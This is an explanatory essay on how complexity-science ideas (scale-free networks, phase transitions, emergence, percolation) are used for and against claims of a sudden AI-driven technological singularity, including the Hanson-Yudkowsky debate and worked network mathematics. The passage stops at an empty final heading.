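# Scale-free networks, self-organisation and computational equivalence in arguments about the technological singularity

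## What the singularity claim is and what it borrows from complexity science

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), transforms civilisation so fast or so deeply that earlier patterns no longer hold. Supporters and critics of the idea both draw on complexity science, the study of systems in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part has. Some writers use its concepts of phase transitions, hubs, avalanches and emergence to argue that AI will change the world suddenly, and others use them to argue that it cannot.

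### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term now used for any version of the singularity in which AI improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop. He wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (extracts at organism.earth).

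Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how quickly. If each generation takes as long to design as the one before, progress is steady. It accelerates only if the designers' abilities grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Whether they do is a question about growth equations that the argument does not settle.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a single computer, from a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. He based his case for rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural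 selection allows, whereas humans run "what if" simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations even faster would open a gap between themselves and humans as wide as the one between humans and other animals. This argument relies on a single precedent, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow.

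Vinge used two images from physics in the essay. He compared the approach of the singularity to a shock wave in a gas, and he used an avalanche, which a small disturbance can start, to suggest that people might still influence the outcome. He also described a future without a singularity, in which engineers fail to automate hardware design as it grows more complex, performance curves level off, and a golden age follows that is also an end of progress.

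### Nine meanings of one word

Anders Sandberg, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later sorted the ways in which writers use the term. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine. Five concern growth or intelligence directly:

- accelerating change, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's usage, in which technology grows exponentially or faster
- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools
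- the intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible

The other four meanings draw on complexity science. In the *phase transition* meaning, the singularity is a shift to a new form of organisation. The cybernetician Valentin Turchin described "metasystem transitions", in which separate systems come under a higher level of control, as single cells did when they formed multicellular bodies. Control is rudimentary at first, and the parts specialise as it improves. Francis Heylighen, another cybernetician, expects technology to bind humanity into a global superorganism in this way, over a relatively short time. Sandberg objects that the transition remains undefined until someone models the parts in detail. The biological examples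 also do not establish how fast it would happen.

The *complexity disaster* is a crisis caused by interconnection. As the parts of a society become more linked, both the benefits and the instability grow until the society can no longer continue in the same way. In a model of cities by Geoffrey West and colleagues, large cities produce more innovation per head, growth outruns resources, and only a new innovation averts collapse. Each such innovation has to come sooner than the last. Pessimists about AI can use this meaning as well as enthusiasts, because the predicted break may be a collapse.

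Vinge is the main source for the *prediction horizon*, a point beyond which people cannot foresee the future because change is too rapid or because minds greater than theirs are directing it. Chaos can also limit prediction. Sandberg describes a market model by Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly set price and quantity in turn. For some supply and demand curves, the sequence becomes chaotic, and small errors in what an observer knows grow exponentially until forecasts are worthless. This unpredictability does not require intelligence in the model, and it can last for a long time without the market being transformed.

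The version of the singularity most useful to sceptics is the *inflexion point*. In this version, technology follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. One reason to expect such a curve is that the universe may contain a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as fewer remain. Technological change would be faster around the inflexion point than at any time before or after.

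Sandberg also warns against reading the word "singularity" mathematically. The infinities in Newton's theory of gravity mark where the theory stops applying, and an infinity in a growth model may likewise mean that some factor outside the model is about to matter. This answers some critics who dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical becomes infinite.

### Three senses of "sudden"

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a change is described as discontinuous, fast or unexpected. A change is *discontinuous*, in the mathematical sense, when the measured state jumps from one value to another, with no values in between, as a control quantity passes a critical point. It is *fast* when it finishes in less time than people need to respond, and *unexpected* when observers failed to foresee it.

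A change can be discontinuous, fast or unexpected, and a lake with boats on it shows how these differ. When the lake freezes in winter, the change is discontinuous because the density jumps from that of water to that of ice, with no values in between. But it is neither fast nor unexpected, since the ice takes weeks to thicken and the owners, who knew it was coming, have already hauled out their boats. A spring flood that raises the lake two metres in an hour is only fast. The level passes smoothly through every height on the way, and forecasters gave warning the evening before, but moving the boats takes three days. A hidden leak that lowers the lake by a centimetre a month is only unexpected. Nobody knows about it until a keel touches mud, but there is still ample time to lengthen the jetties.

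In the freezing lake, the discontinuity is in how the water's state depends on its temperature. How long the lake takes to freeze depends on how quickly the temperature changes and how much water there is.

Sandberg's "linear takeover" model, which formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI counterpart to the example of the lake and the leak. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Observers notice differences near the human level far more than differences well below it, so apparent intelligence is an exponential function of actual intelligence. If the actual level rises by one unit a year, the apparent level multiplies by about 2.7 a year, or about 22,000 over ten years. Because 63 per cent of that rise comes in the final year, people would report a leap even though actual machine intelligence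 had risen at a constant rate.

Vinge explicitly claims that the singularity will probably come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far" and that the event that triggers it will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who cause it. Neither claim requires a discontinuity, and Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes a smooth curve.

### Networks, power laws and phase transitions

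A network is a set of nodes with links between them, such as web pages and hyperlinks, or AI agents and the channels through which they exchange messages. The degree of a node is the number of its links. In a scale-free network the degrees follow a power law, which means the probability that a node has degree *k* is proportional to *k* to the power of minus gamma, where gamma is a fixed positive number. If gamma is 3, nodes with 100 links are a thousand times rarer than nodes with ten, and nodes with 1,000 links are a thousand times rarer again. Because this ratio is the same at every starting degree, the network has no typical degree, and hence no "scale". Human height, by contrast, clusters around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. A power law is one of several kinds of distribution that statisticians call "heavy-tailed", meaning that they have many more extreme values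 than a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

The well-connected nodes in the tail are called hubs. They interest writers on the singularity because anything that reaches a hub can spread to much of the network in a few steps.

A phase transition is a change in the overall state of a system when a control quantity passes a critical value. In physics this change need not be a jump, although popular usage treats the two as synonyms. McKenzie (2025) explains in *Emergence*, a review of the subject, that properties such as density jump in a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, the measured state grows from zero without a gap. For example, iron has no magnetisation above its critical temperature and gains it smoothly as it cools below that temperature, though the rate of change may jump at the critical point.

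A jump and a qualitatively new state can also occur separately. When a liquid boils, its density may fall by orders of magnitude, but McKenzie does not consider liquid and gas qualitatively different, because a suitable path of pressures and temperatures turns one smoothly into the other. Glasses, by contrast, gain new properties through a gradual crossover as they cool. Anyone who calls the singularity a phase transition therefore has to specify which kind they mean and what the control quantity is.

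Self-organisation is the formation of order from local interactions without a central controller. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a tornado, which keeps its shape although it consists only of air and water molecules. Some systems under a slow, steady load settle, without being tuned, into a state where disturbances of all sizes occur. This is called self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile that gains one grain at a time and has avalanches ranging from tiny to huge.

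Whether such physics applies to AI depends partly on where the order comes from. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish between systems that produce complex behaviour from simple, near-identical parts, such as crystals, and systems that extract their structure from a complex environment. Brains, economies and language models are of the second kind, because learning or training adjusts their components individually. Their order does not come "for free" as a crystal's does, so anyone who argues from sandpiles to trained networks has to identify the mechanism that makes them alike.

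### Emergence, weak and strong

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts lack and that new, simpler variables can describe. The modern discussion goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts.

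Anderson's simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that inverts, or turns itself inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Chemists observe no measurable inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living thing keeps its handedness permanently. The laws of physics treat left and right alike throughout, yet fixed handedness emerges over the series without any single step producing it.

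Anderson also wrote about sharp change. A crystal "suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry", and phase transitions become mathematically sharp in the limit of infinitely many particles, though real systems only approach that limit. The essay better supports the idea that new behaviour is hard to predict than the idea that it arrives quickly. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, thirty years before they explained it. Anderson also thought there might be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in cultural systems and how it appears in simple physics.

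In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. He considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence. Bedau calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders in philosophy kept citing the same two authors' papers from about twenty-five years earlier. An argument for the singularity that needed strong emergence in machines would rest on an idea with almost no scientific support.

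Bedau's own definition of weak emergence is more exact than Chalmers's. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads outward and sends out smaller patterns that glide away across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the game, which shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau insists that the need to simulate is a fact about the system and not a result of human ignorance. Even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would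 have to step through it, only more quickly.

The distinction matters when "sudden" means unexpected. A pattern that is unexpected in Chalmers's sense may become predictable as people learn more, but in Bedau's cases there is no shortcut to predicting the outcome. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls processes without such a shortcut computationally irreducible. He also conjectures that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication, which he calls the principle of computational equivalence. None of these definitions specifies a rate of change, so a weakly emergent pattern may take ten steps to form or ten million.

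Yudkowsky, though a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, thinks the word "emergence" does more harm than good. *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), on the site Read the Sequences, argues that people offer the word as an explanation when it explains nothing. The usual definition, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. Calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" yields no new predictions about any mind and leaves intelligence as mysterious as before. Yudkowsky accepts "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model that others can judge on its merits.

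One response is that calling a property emergent does rule something out. In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, the LessWrong forum user DragonGod points out that mass is not emergent, since particles already have it, and that calling consciousness emergent predicts that single neurons are not conscious. This is true but not very informative, because the definition also covers trivial properties. A commenter objected that weighing more than a kilogram would then count as an emergent property of a brain, and Chalmers had already remarked that filing cabinets have plenty of emergent properties on such a definition.

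Krakauer and colleagues have a better answer, which is to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a smaller description can replace the detailed one and still predict what the system will do. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which ignores the position and momentum of individual molecules and predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. This meets Yudkowsky's condition, because the smaller description is a model whose predictions can turn out to be wrong. It also makes emergence much less dramatic. They write that there is "no requirement for discontinuity", and they criticise AI researchers who use "emergence" for any abrupt gain in a language model's abilities.

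Other classifications allow more readily for abrupt change. Fromm (2005), in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, holds that emergence usually comes with a jump to a new level. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, sort cases by how directly the higher level follows from the lower. This bears on how hard a change is to foresee but does not determine its speed. On the stricter usage, someone who says that superintelligence will "emerge" from a large enough system has not forecast its timing until they name the variables and show that those variables jump.

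The table sets out how the two sides use each of the borrowed ideas.

| Borrowed idea | Argument for sudden change | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free networks | A few hubs reach most of the network, so an innovation or a failure at a hub spreads quickly. | Most nodes have few links, so most local events stay local. Hubs themselves build up gradually. |
| Thresholds in networks | A few extra links past a critical number join scattered clusters into one that spans the system. | The spanning cluster can grow from nothing without a jump, and a known threshold gives warning. |
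| Emergence | Wholes gain abilities that their parts lack, usually with a leap to a new level (Fromm). | Emergence requires a simpler predictive description and no discontinuity (Krakauer and colleagues). |
| Self-organised criticality | Systems drift unaided to a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. | Most avalanches are small, and even a huge one leaves the system running by the same rules. |
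| Computational equivalence | Very simple systems already reach the highest sophistication, and irreducible processes give observers no way to see ahead. | If human thought is already at that level, machines have no higher one to leap to, and irreducibility limits their foresight as well. |

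## Mathematical proofs: when a growing network changes suddenly

Mathematicians can solve some simple network models exactly, and so prove whether a small change in the number of links makes the whole network jump from one state to another. In a few of these models it does, but the cause is not hubs, the feature that writers on the singularity cite most often.

### The giant component

The oldest model is the random graph that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. It has *N* nodes, and every pair of nodes has the same small probability *p* of sharing a link. The control quantity is the mean degree, *c*, which is the average number of links per node and is about *pN*.

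When *c* is near zero, the graph consists of scattered fragments. When *c* is large, most nodes belong to a giant component, a connected cluster whose share of all nodes stays fixed as the network grows. Percolation theory is the study of how such clusters form and break up.

A short calculation gives the size of the giant component. Let *S* be the share of nodes in it, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen node belongs to it. A node stays outside only if none of its links leads to a member. Any other node has a chance *pS* of being both a neighbour and a member, so the chance that none of the *N* others is both is (1 − *pS*) to the power *N*. For large *N* this equals exp(−*cS*), and therefore

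*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*).

*How to calculate the main characteristics of random graphs* gives the same equation and compares it with simulated graphs. The equation always has the solution *S* = 0. It has a positive solution only if *c* is greater than 1, because the right-hand side starts from zero with slope *c* and becomes less steep as *S* increases.

Mark Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* also gives a formula for the size of the clusters outside the giant component. Below the threshold, the cluster containing a randomly chosen node has 1/(1 − *c*) members on average. The table combines the two results.

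| Mean degree *c* | Share of nodes in the giant component | Average cluster around a node outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 nodes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 | 101 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The transition is continuous but steep. Just above the threshold, *S* is about 2(*c* − 1), so the giant component grows from zero without a jump. A network of a million nodes reaches the threshold at 500,000 links, and another 50,000 links join about 176,000 nodes into one cluster. The last column shows that ordinary clusters grow as *c* approaches 1, which gives warning of the transition. The model does not include how quickly links appear, so it cannot be used to predict how long these changes take.

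### Chain reactions and Fermi's reactor

One way to find the cluster around a node is to follow its links to its neighbours, then follow theirs, and so on. In a large random graph with few links per node, this search rarely comes back to a node it has already reached. As *A General Formalism for Inhomogeneous Random Graphs* explains, the search then reduces to a branching process, in which each node leads to a random number of new ones, *c* on average. Branching processes also describe the early days of an epidemic and the neutrons in a reactor.

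Let *k* be the average number of further events that one event triggers. (In this subsection *k* is not a degree.) A single event leads on average to *k* events in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. For *k* below 1 the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 events at *k* = 0.9 and about 1,667 at *k* = 0.9994. For *k* of 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, though most chains may still die out. If the number of events triggered by each event varies like the number of links per node in a random graph, the chance that a chain never ends is the *S* of the equation above, with *k* in place of *c*. At *k* = 1.0006 that chance is about 0.0012.

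The figure 1.0006 comes from the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky used to argue that self-improving AI could change abruptly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued, from 2008 onward, over how quickly an AI could improve itself. In one post, Yudkowsky describes the experiment of 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Each time the rod moved, the neutron count rose and levelled off, as expected when *k* is below 1 and every chain is finite. After the last pull, the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky argues that 0.9994 and 1.0006 are nearly the same number but have opposite consequences. An AI would stall if each improvement led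 to slightly less than one further improvement, but would keep improving if each led to slightly more than one. A sudden gain in computing power might push a slowly self-improving AI past this threshold, just as extra uranium bricks raised *k* in Chicago.

The comparison is right about the threshold, but a reaction that has crossed it can still be slow, because its speed also depends on the time between generations. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the example of Fermi's pile. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission come out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them the pile would have had a *k* of 0.9946 and died down, so the late neutrons set its pace. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. At that *k* a doubling takes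 about 1,155 generations, however long each generation lasts. Forecasting the speed of self-improvement therefore requires both *k* and the time between improvements. Yudkowsky reserves "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

He sets out three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, there is a "fizzle", perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, the world economy grows faster but still smoothly, a view he attributes to Hanson. He expects an explosion only if *k* is well above 1 and generations are short. He says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds.

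The branching process also assumes that *k* stays the same between generations. That is a good approximation for a reactor over half an hour, because the neutrons use up very little of the uranium. Yudkowsky concedes that self-improvement differs, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Suppose *k* starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 each generation as the easy improvements run out. Activity grows by about 70 per cent and then declines, although the process started well above the threshold. Each improvement could equally make the next one easier, so that *k* rises.

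Hanson replied mostly on method, arguing that anyone can invent an abstraction to fit a distant event, and that people should trust one only after it has worked on familiar cases. The familiar cases closest to a general growth in capability are economies, where, according to research, most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances by many people. On that view, no single project does enough of the world's thinking to start self-sustaining growth alone. Hanson added that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth rates had risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. He accepted that the whole world economy might speed up greatly, but doubted that one machine could outrun it.

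Yudkowsky answered that the same history fits many abstractions, and asked which of them would have predicted human intelligence if tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that there might not have been enough evidence for any of them to do so. The mathematics does not favour either side, because the formula for *k* applies equally to one machine and to an entire economy. They disagree about the size of *k* and about how much of the world must be counted for *k* to exceed 1.

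### How hubs grow

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, most nodes have close to the average number of links, and large hubs are exponentially rare. Albert-László Barabási and colleagues expected the same of the Web when they mapped a small part of it in 1998. *The physics of the Web* reports that they instead found power laws, with exponents of about 2.1 for incoming links and 2.45 for outgoing ones. Later surveys dispute how many real networks are scale-free. Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a model in which, unlike in the random graph, the network grows and new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links.

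At each step of the Barabási–Albert model one node arrives and makes *m* links, choosing existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. After *t* steps there are *mt* links. Each has two ends, so the degrees add up to 2*mt*. A node of degree *k* therefore gains links at a rate of *m* × *k*/(2*mt*), or *k*/(2*t*). The solution of this equation for a node that arrived at step *s* is

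*k* = *m*√(*t*/*s*).

A node thus has more than *k* links only if it arrived before step *tm*²/*k*². Because nodes arrive at a constant rate, the share that arrived before then is *m*²/*k*². The share with *k* links is the rate at which *m*²/*k*² falls as *k* rises. This rate is 2*m*²/*k*³, a power law with gamma equal to 3.

This process is gradual. A hub doubles its links only when the network has grown fourfold, and the hubs with the most links at the end are mostly the oldest nodes.

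One variant of preferential attachment has a phase transition. Ginestra Bianconi and Barabási gave each node a "fitness", a fixed ability to attract links, so that a fitter newcomer can overtake older nodes. For some distributions of fitness, the fittest node ends up with a fixed share of all the links, however large the network grows. The equations are those of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas whose atoms all collect in the lowest energy state. This winner-takes-all outcome is the closest preferential attachment comes to the idea of one system taking over. Whether it occurs depends on the distribution of fitness, which Barabási wrote was not yet known for the Web or the Internet.

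### Why hubs remove the threshold but smooth the onset

A node with ten links is ten times as likely to lie at the end of a randomly chosen link as a node with one. The average degree of a node reached this way is κ (kappa), the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. One of its links leads back, so on average κ − 1 lead onward. If this number is greater than 1, the links keep branching, as in a chain reaction, and a giant component exists.

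Now suppose that random failures remove a share *f* of the nodes. Each onward link then reaches a working node with probability 1 − *f*, and the giant component survives as long as (1 − *f*)(κ − 1) is greater than 1. The network falls apart at

*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1),

a result that Reuven Cohen and colleagues derived in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*.

Epidemics have a similar threshold. In the standard model where nodes can catch the infection again after recovering, the spreading rate is the average number of times an infected node passes the infection along each of its links before it recovers. Early in an outbreak, an infected node has κ neighbours on average, so the infection takes hold if the spreading rate is above 1/κ. All κ links count here, because a node can reinfect the neighbour it caught the infection from.

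If gamma is 3 or less, ever larger hubs appear as the network grows, so the mean squared degree and κ both grow without limit. In an infinite network, random failures then destroy the giant component only if they remove every node, and even the weakest infection can spread. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are small but not zero. The table gives values for networks with gamma 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, in which the largest hub has about *N* to the power 2/3 links, as expected by chance.

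| Network | Largest hub | κ | Epidemic threshold 1/κ | Share of nodes that must fail at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, 1,000 nodes | 100 links | 7.7 | 0.13 | 85% |
| Scale-free, 1 million nodes | 10,000 | 77 | 0.013 | 98.7% |
| Scale-free, 1 billion nodes | 1 million | 766 | 0.0013 | 99.9% |
| Erdős–Rényi, mean degree 1.95 | few links | 2.95 | 0.34 | 49% |

Cohen and colleagues put the removal threshold for the Internet above 99 per cent of nodes. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Duncan Callaway and colleagues cut off the tail of the distribution at around 100 links and still found a threshold above 80 per cent.

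In scale-free networks with a zero threshold, the giant component grows slowly at first, which counts against the argument that these networks change suddenly. The zero threshold itself seems to support that argument, since any innovation or failure, however feeble, could spread across the network. Near a threshold, the giant component's share of the nodes is proportional to the distance past the threshold raised to a power, beta, so a larger beta means a flatter start. In the Erdős–Rényi graph, beta is 1. *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks* gives beta as 1/(3 − gamma) when gamma lies between 2 and 3, so beta is 2 at gamma 2.5 and 5 at gamma 2.8.

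The giant component is small when few links work because hubs are few. Suppose only a small share *q* of the links work, and let *x* be the chance that a link leads to the giant component. When *x* is small, only a node with more than about 1/*x* links is likely to have another connection to the component. Nodes that large hold a share of link ends proportional to *x* to the power (gamma − 2). So *x* is roughly *q* times that share, which makes *x* roughly *q* to the power 1/(3 − gamma). A network with hardly any working links can still have a giant component, but the component consists of hubs and the few ordinary nodes with a working link to one.

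In a scale-free network with gamma at 2.5, the giant component contains about one node in 3,000 when 1 per cent of links work, and about 2.4 per cent of nodes when 10 per cent work. An Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree has no giant component until 51 per cent of its links work, but at 60 per cent the component contains 27 per cent of its nodes. The giant component therefore appears much more suddenly in the network without hubs. If nodes fail instead of links, the scale-free network's giant component grows even more slowly at first. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) gives a beta of (4 − gamma)/(3 − gamma) for this case, which is 3 at gamma 2.5.

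Hubs make the first stage of spreading faster. At a spreading rate of 0.05, an early case leads on average to nearly four new cases in the million-node scale-free network, but to only 0.15 in the Erdős–Rényi graph, where the outbreak dies out. It is fair to infer that spreading in a scale-free network will be fast at first, but not that it will be discontinuous, because hubs remove the critical point at which a jump would have to occur.

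### Attacks and interdependent networks

The calculations so far assume that failures strike at random, but an attacker who knows the degrees can remove the hubs first. In *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), Artime, Grassia and colleagues call networks that withstand random failures but not such attacks "robust-yet-fragile". Their equations show that removing every node with nine or more links, about 2 per cent of all nodes, destroys the giant component of the scale-free network with gamma 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1. Random failures would have to remove practically all the nodes to do the same. Even under attack, the giant component shrinks to nothing without a jump, but over a narrow range of removals.

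A true jump occurs when two networks depend on each other. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues analysed pairs of networks in which each node needs a partner in the other network. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. When some nodes fail, others lose their connection to the giant component of their own network and stop working. Their partners then fail, which cuts off more nodes in the second network, and the damage passes back and forth.

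For two Erdős–Rényi networks with the same mean degree *c*, the algebra is short. Let *q* be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and *P* the share still working when the cascade ends. A node still works only if it survived the initial failure and has a link to other working nodes in both networks, so

*P* = *q*(1 − exp(−*cP*))².

Because of the square, the right-hand side is about *qc*²*P*² when *P* is small. This is smaller than *P*, so no small positive solution exists, and the working share is therefore either zero or substantial. The positive solution vanishes when *qc* falls below about 2.46, at which point *P* is still 1.26/*c*. With a mean degree of 4, the working share of a single network shrinks smoothly, reaching zero when 75 per cent of its nodes are removed. The interdependent pair collapses at 39 per cent, when the working share drops from 31 per cent to zero.

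Like the freezing of the lake, even this collapse can take time, although it is discontinuous in the control quantity. Shnerb (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, studied the plateau before the collapse, when the cascade continues slowly. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) also finds a slow cascade first, followed by a damaged region that spreads through the rest of the network.

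Physicists have reproduced this kind of sudden change in the laboratory. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) describes an experiment with coupled layers of superconducting material. A grain that loses its superconductivity gives off heat, which makes grains in the neighbouring layer lose theirs, and the whole system switches abruptly, as the theory predicts. *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports that even a single layer made the same kind of jump when enough heat spread through it, and that the outcome depended on how well the material underneath conducted heat.

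Of these results, the one on interdependence best supports those who expect discontinuous change, since modern infrastructure is plainly interdependent to some degree. But the theorem describes a collapse, so it fits Sandberg's "complexity disaster" much better than an intelligence explosion.

### Explosive percolation

A single network can come very close to a jump if some rule holds back its large clusters. In 2000 Dimitris Achlioptas suggested a variant of the random graph in which two possible links are drawn at random at each step and only one is added. Under the "product rule", the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join are multiplied, and the link with the smaller product is added. For example, a link between a cluster of ten nodes and a single node (product 10) is chosen over a link between clusters of ten and six (product 60). Medium-sized clusters accumulate and then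 merge in quick succession.

In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer reported simulations in which the largest cluster grew from at most √*N* nodes to at least half the network within 2*N*^(2/3) steps. In a network of a million nodes, that means growing from a thousand nodes to half a million while the agent adds 20,000 links. As *N* increases, the fraction of all steps that this growth takes approaches zero, so they concluded that the transition was discontinuous. *Explosive Percolation* (Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues, 2014) explains that this test was unreliable, because it also indicated a jump when Robert Ziff applied it to ordinary percolation on a square grid, which is known to be continuous.

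da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, studied a rule that suppresses large clusters even more strongly. It draws two random nodes and keeps the one in the smaller cluster, does the same with a second pair, and links the two nodes it has kept. A simulation with two billion nodes could not settle whether the giant component jumped. The team then solved the equations for an infinite network numerically, for clusters of up to a million nodes. The giant component appeared at 0.9232 links per node, where the ordinary random graph needs only 0.5, and it grew with a beta of about 0.0555, very close to 1/18. A beta so near zero makes the curve almost vertical at the start, but it does start from zero.

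This was strong evidence but not yet a proof. In *Achlioptas Process Phase Transitions Are Continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2012) objected that the analytic part of da Costa and colleagues' argument assumed continuity from the start. Riordan and Warnke proved that the transition is continuous for every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random nodes at each step, including the product rule.

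The proof combines two observations. If a fixed share of all nodes lies in clusters of at least *k* nodes, a giant component forms within a number of steps proportional to *N*/*k*, because the draws keep landing in those clusters and the rule has to join some of them. A cluster of about *k* nodes also tends to last for a number of steps proportional to *N*/*k*, because a random draw seldom hits it. If the giant component appeared with a jump, too few steps would remain shortly before the jump to assemble it from small pieces, so for every size *k* a fixed share of the nodes would already lie in clusters larger than *k*. If clusters of roughly *k* nodes held much of this share, many of them would survive to the threshold, by the second observation. The survivors of all sizes together cannot contain more nodes than the network has, so this could happen at only a few sizes. For large *k*, then,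 most of the share would lie in clusters far larger than *k*. By the first observation, those would have merged into a giant component before the supposed threshold, which is a contradiction.

A finite network can change abruptly even if the same transition is continuous in an infinite one. If *S* grows as the distance past the threshold to the power 1/18, the distance needed to reach a given *S* is proportional to *S* to the power 18. The table applies this to a network of a billion nodes, with the constant of proportionality set to 1.

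| Share of nodes in the giant component | Links past the threshold, ordinary random graph | Links past the threshold, da Costa and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 million | fewer than 1 |
| 30% | 94 million | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 193 million | about 3,800 |

"Fewer than 1" is not literal, because the threshold in a finite network is blurred. Da Costa and colleagues' scaling law implies that for a billion nodes the blur is some tens of links wide, in a network that already has more than 900 million links by then. They point out that even with 10^18 nodes, a single link past the threshold would correspond to a giant component containing about a tenth of the nodes. An observer could not tell such a network from one with a true jump, so a sceptic cannot cite the proof of continuity as a reason to expect gradual change.

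Some rules do produce a true jump. One kind compares a number of candidate links that grows without limit as the network grows, so Riordan and Warnke's theorem does not apply to it. Another kind, which Young Sul Cho found in 2025, moves existing links. *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* (Cho, 2026) describes a version on a branching tree, where each node has three possible links to the level below. After each link is added at random, the rule moves the links of the node above to the lower neighbours with the smallest clusters. It repeats this level by level up the tree until it reaches a node with no link to its parent. Even at the threshold, this affects fewer than three nodes per added link on average. Yet the chance that the top of the tree connects to the bottom jumps from 0 to 0.67 when 65 per cent of the possible links are in place. In a second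 network, without the tree structure, the largest cluster jumps to 42 per cent of all nodes, but the number of nodes whose links have to move grows without limit near the threshold.

A rule that holds back large clusters can also override the smoothing effect of hubs. In *A hybrid percolation transition at a finite transition point in scale-free networks* (2021), such a rule gives a network with gamma 2.4 a threshold above zero. The giant component first appears with 33 to 76 per cent of the nodes, depending on the model's setting.

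In all these cases the change is abrupt because the process keeps clusters apart for as long as possible, which leaves many of them ready to merge at once. Anyone arguing from explosive percolation to sudden change in society would have to identify something that delays merging in the same way. Finding real processes that work this way was still an important open problem when Bastas and colleagues reviewed the field.

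### From a model to a real system

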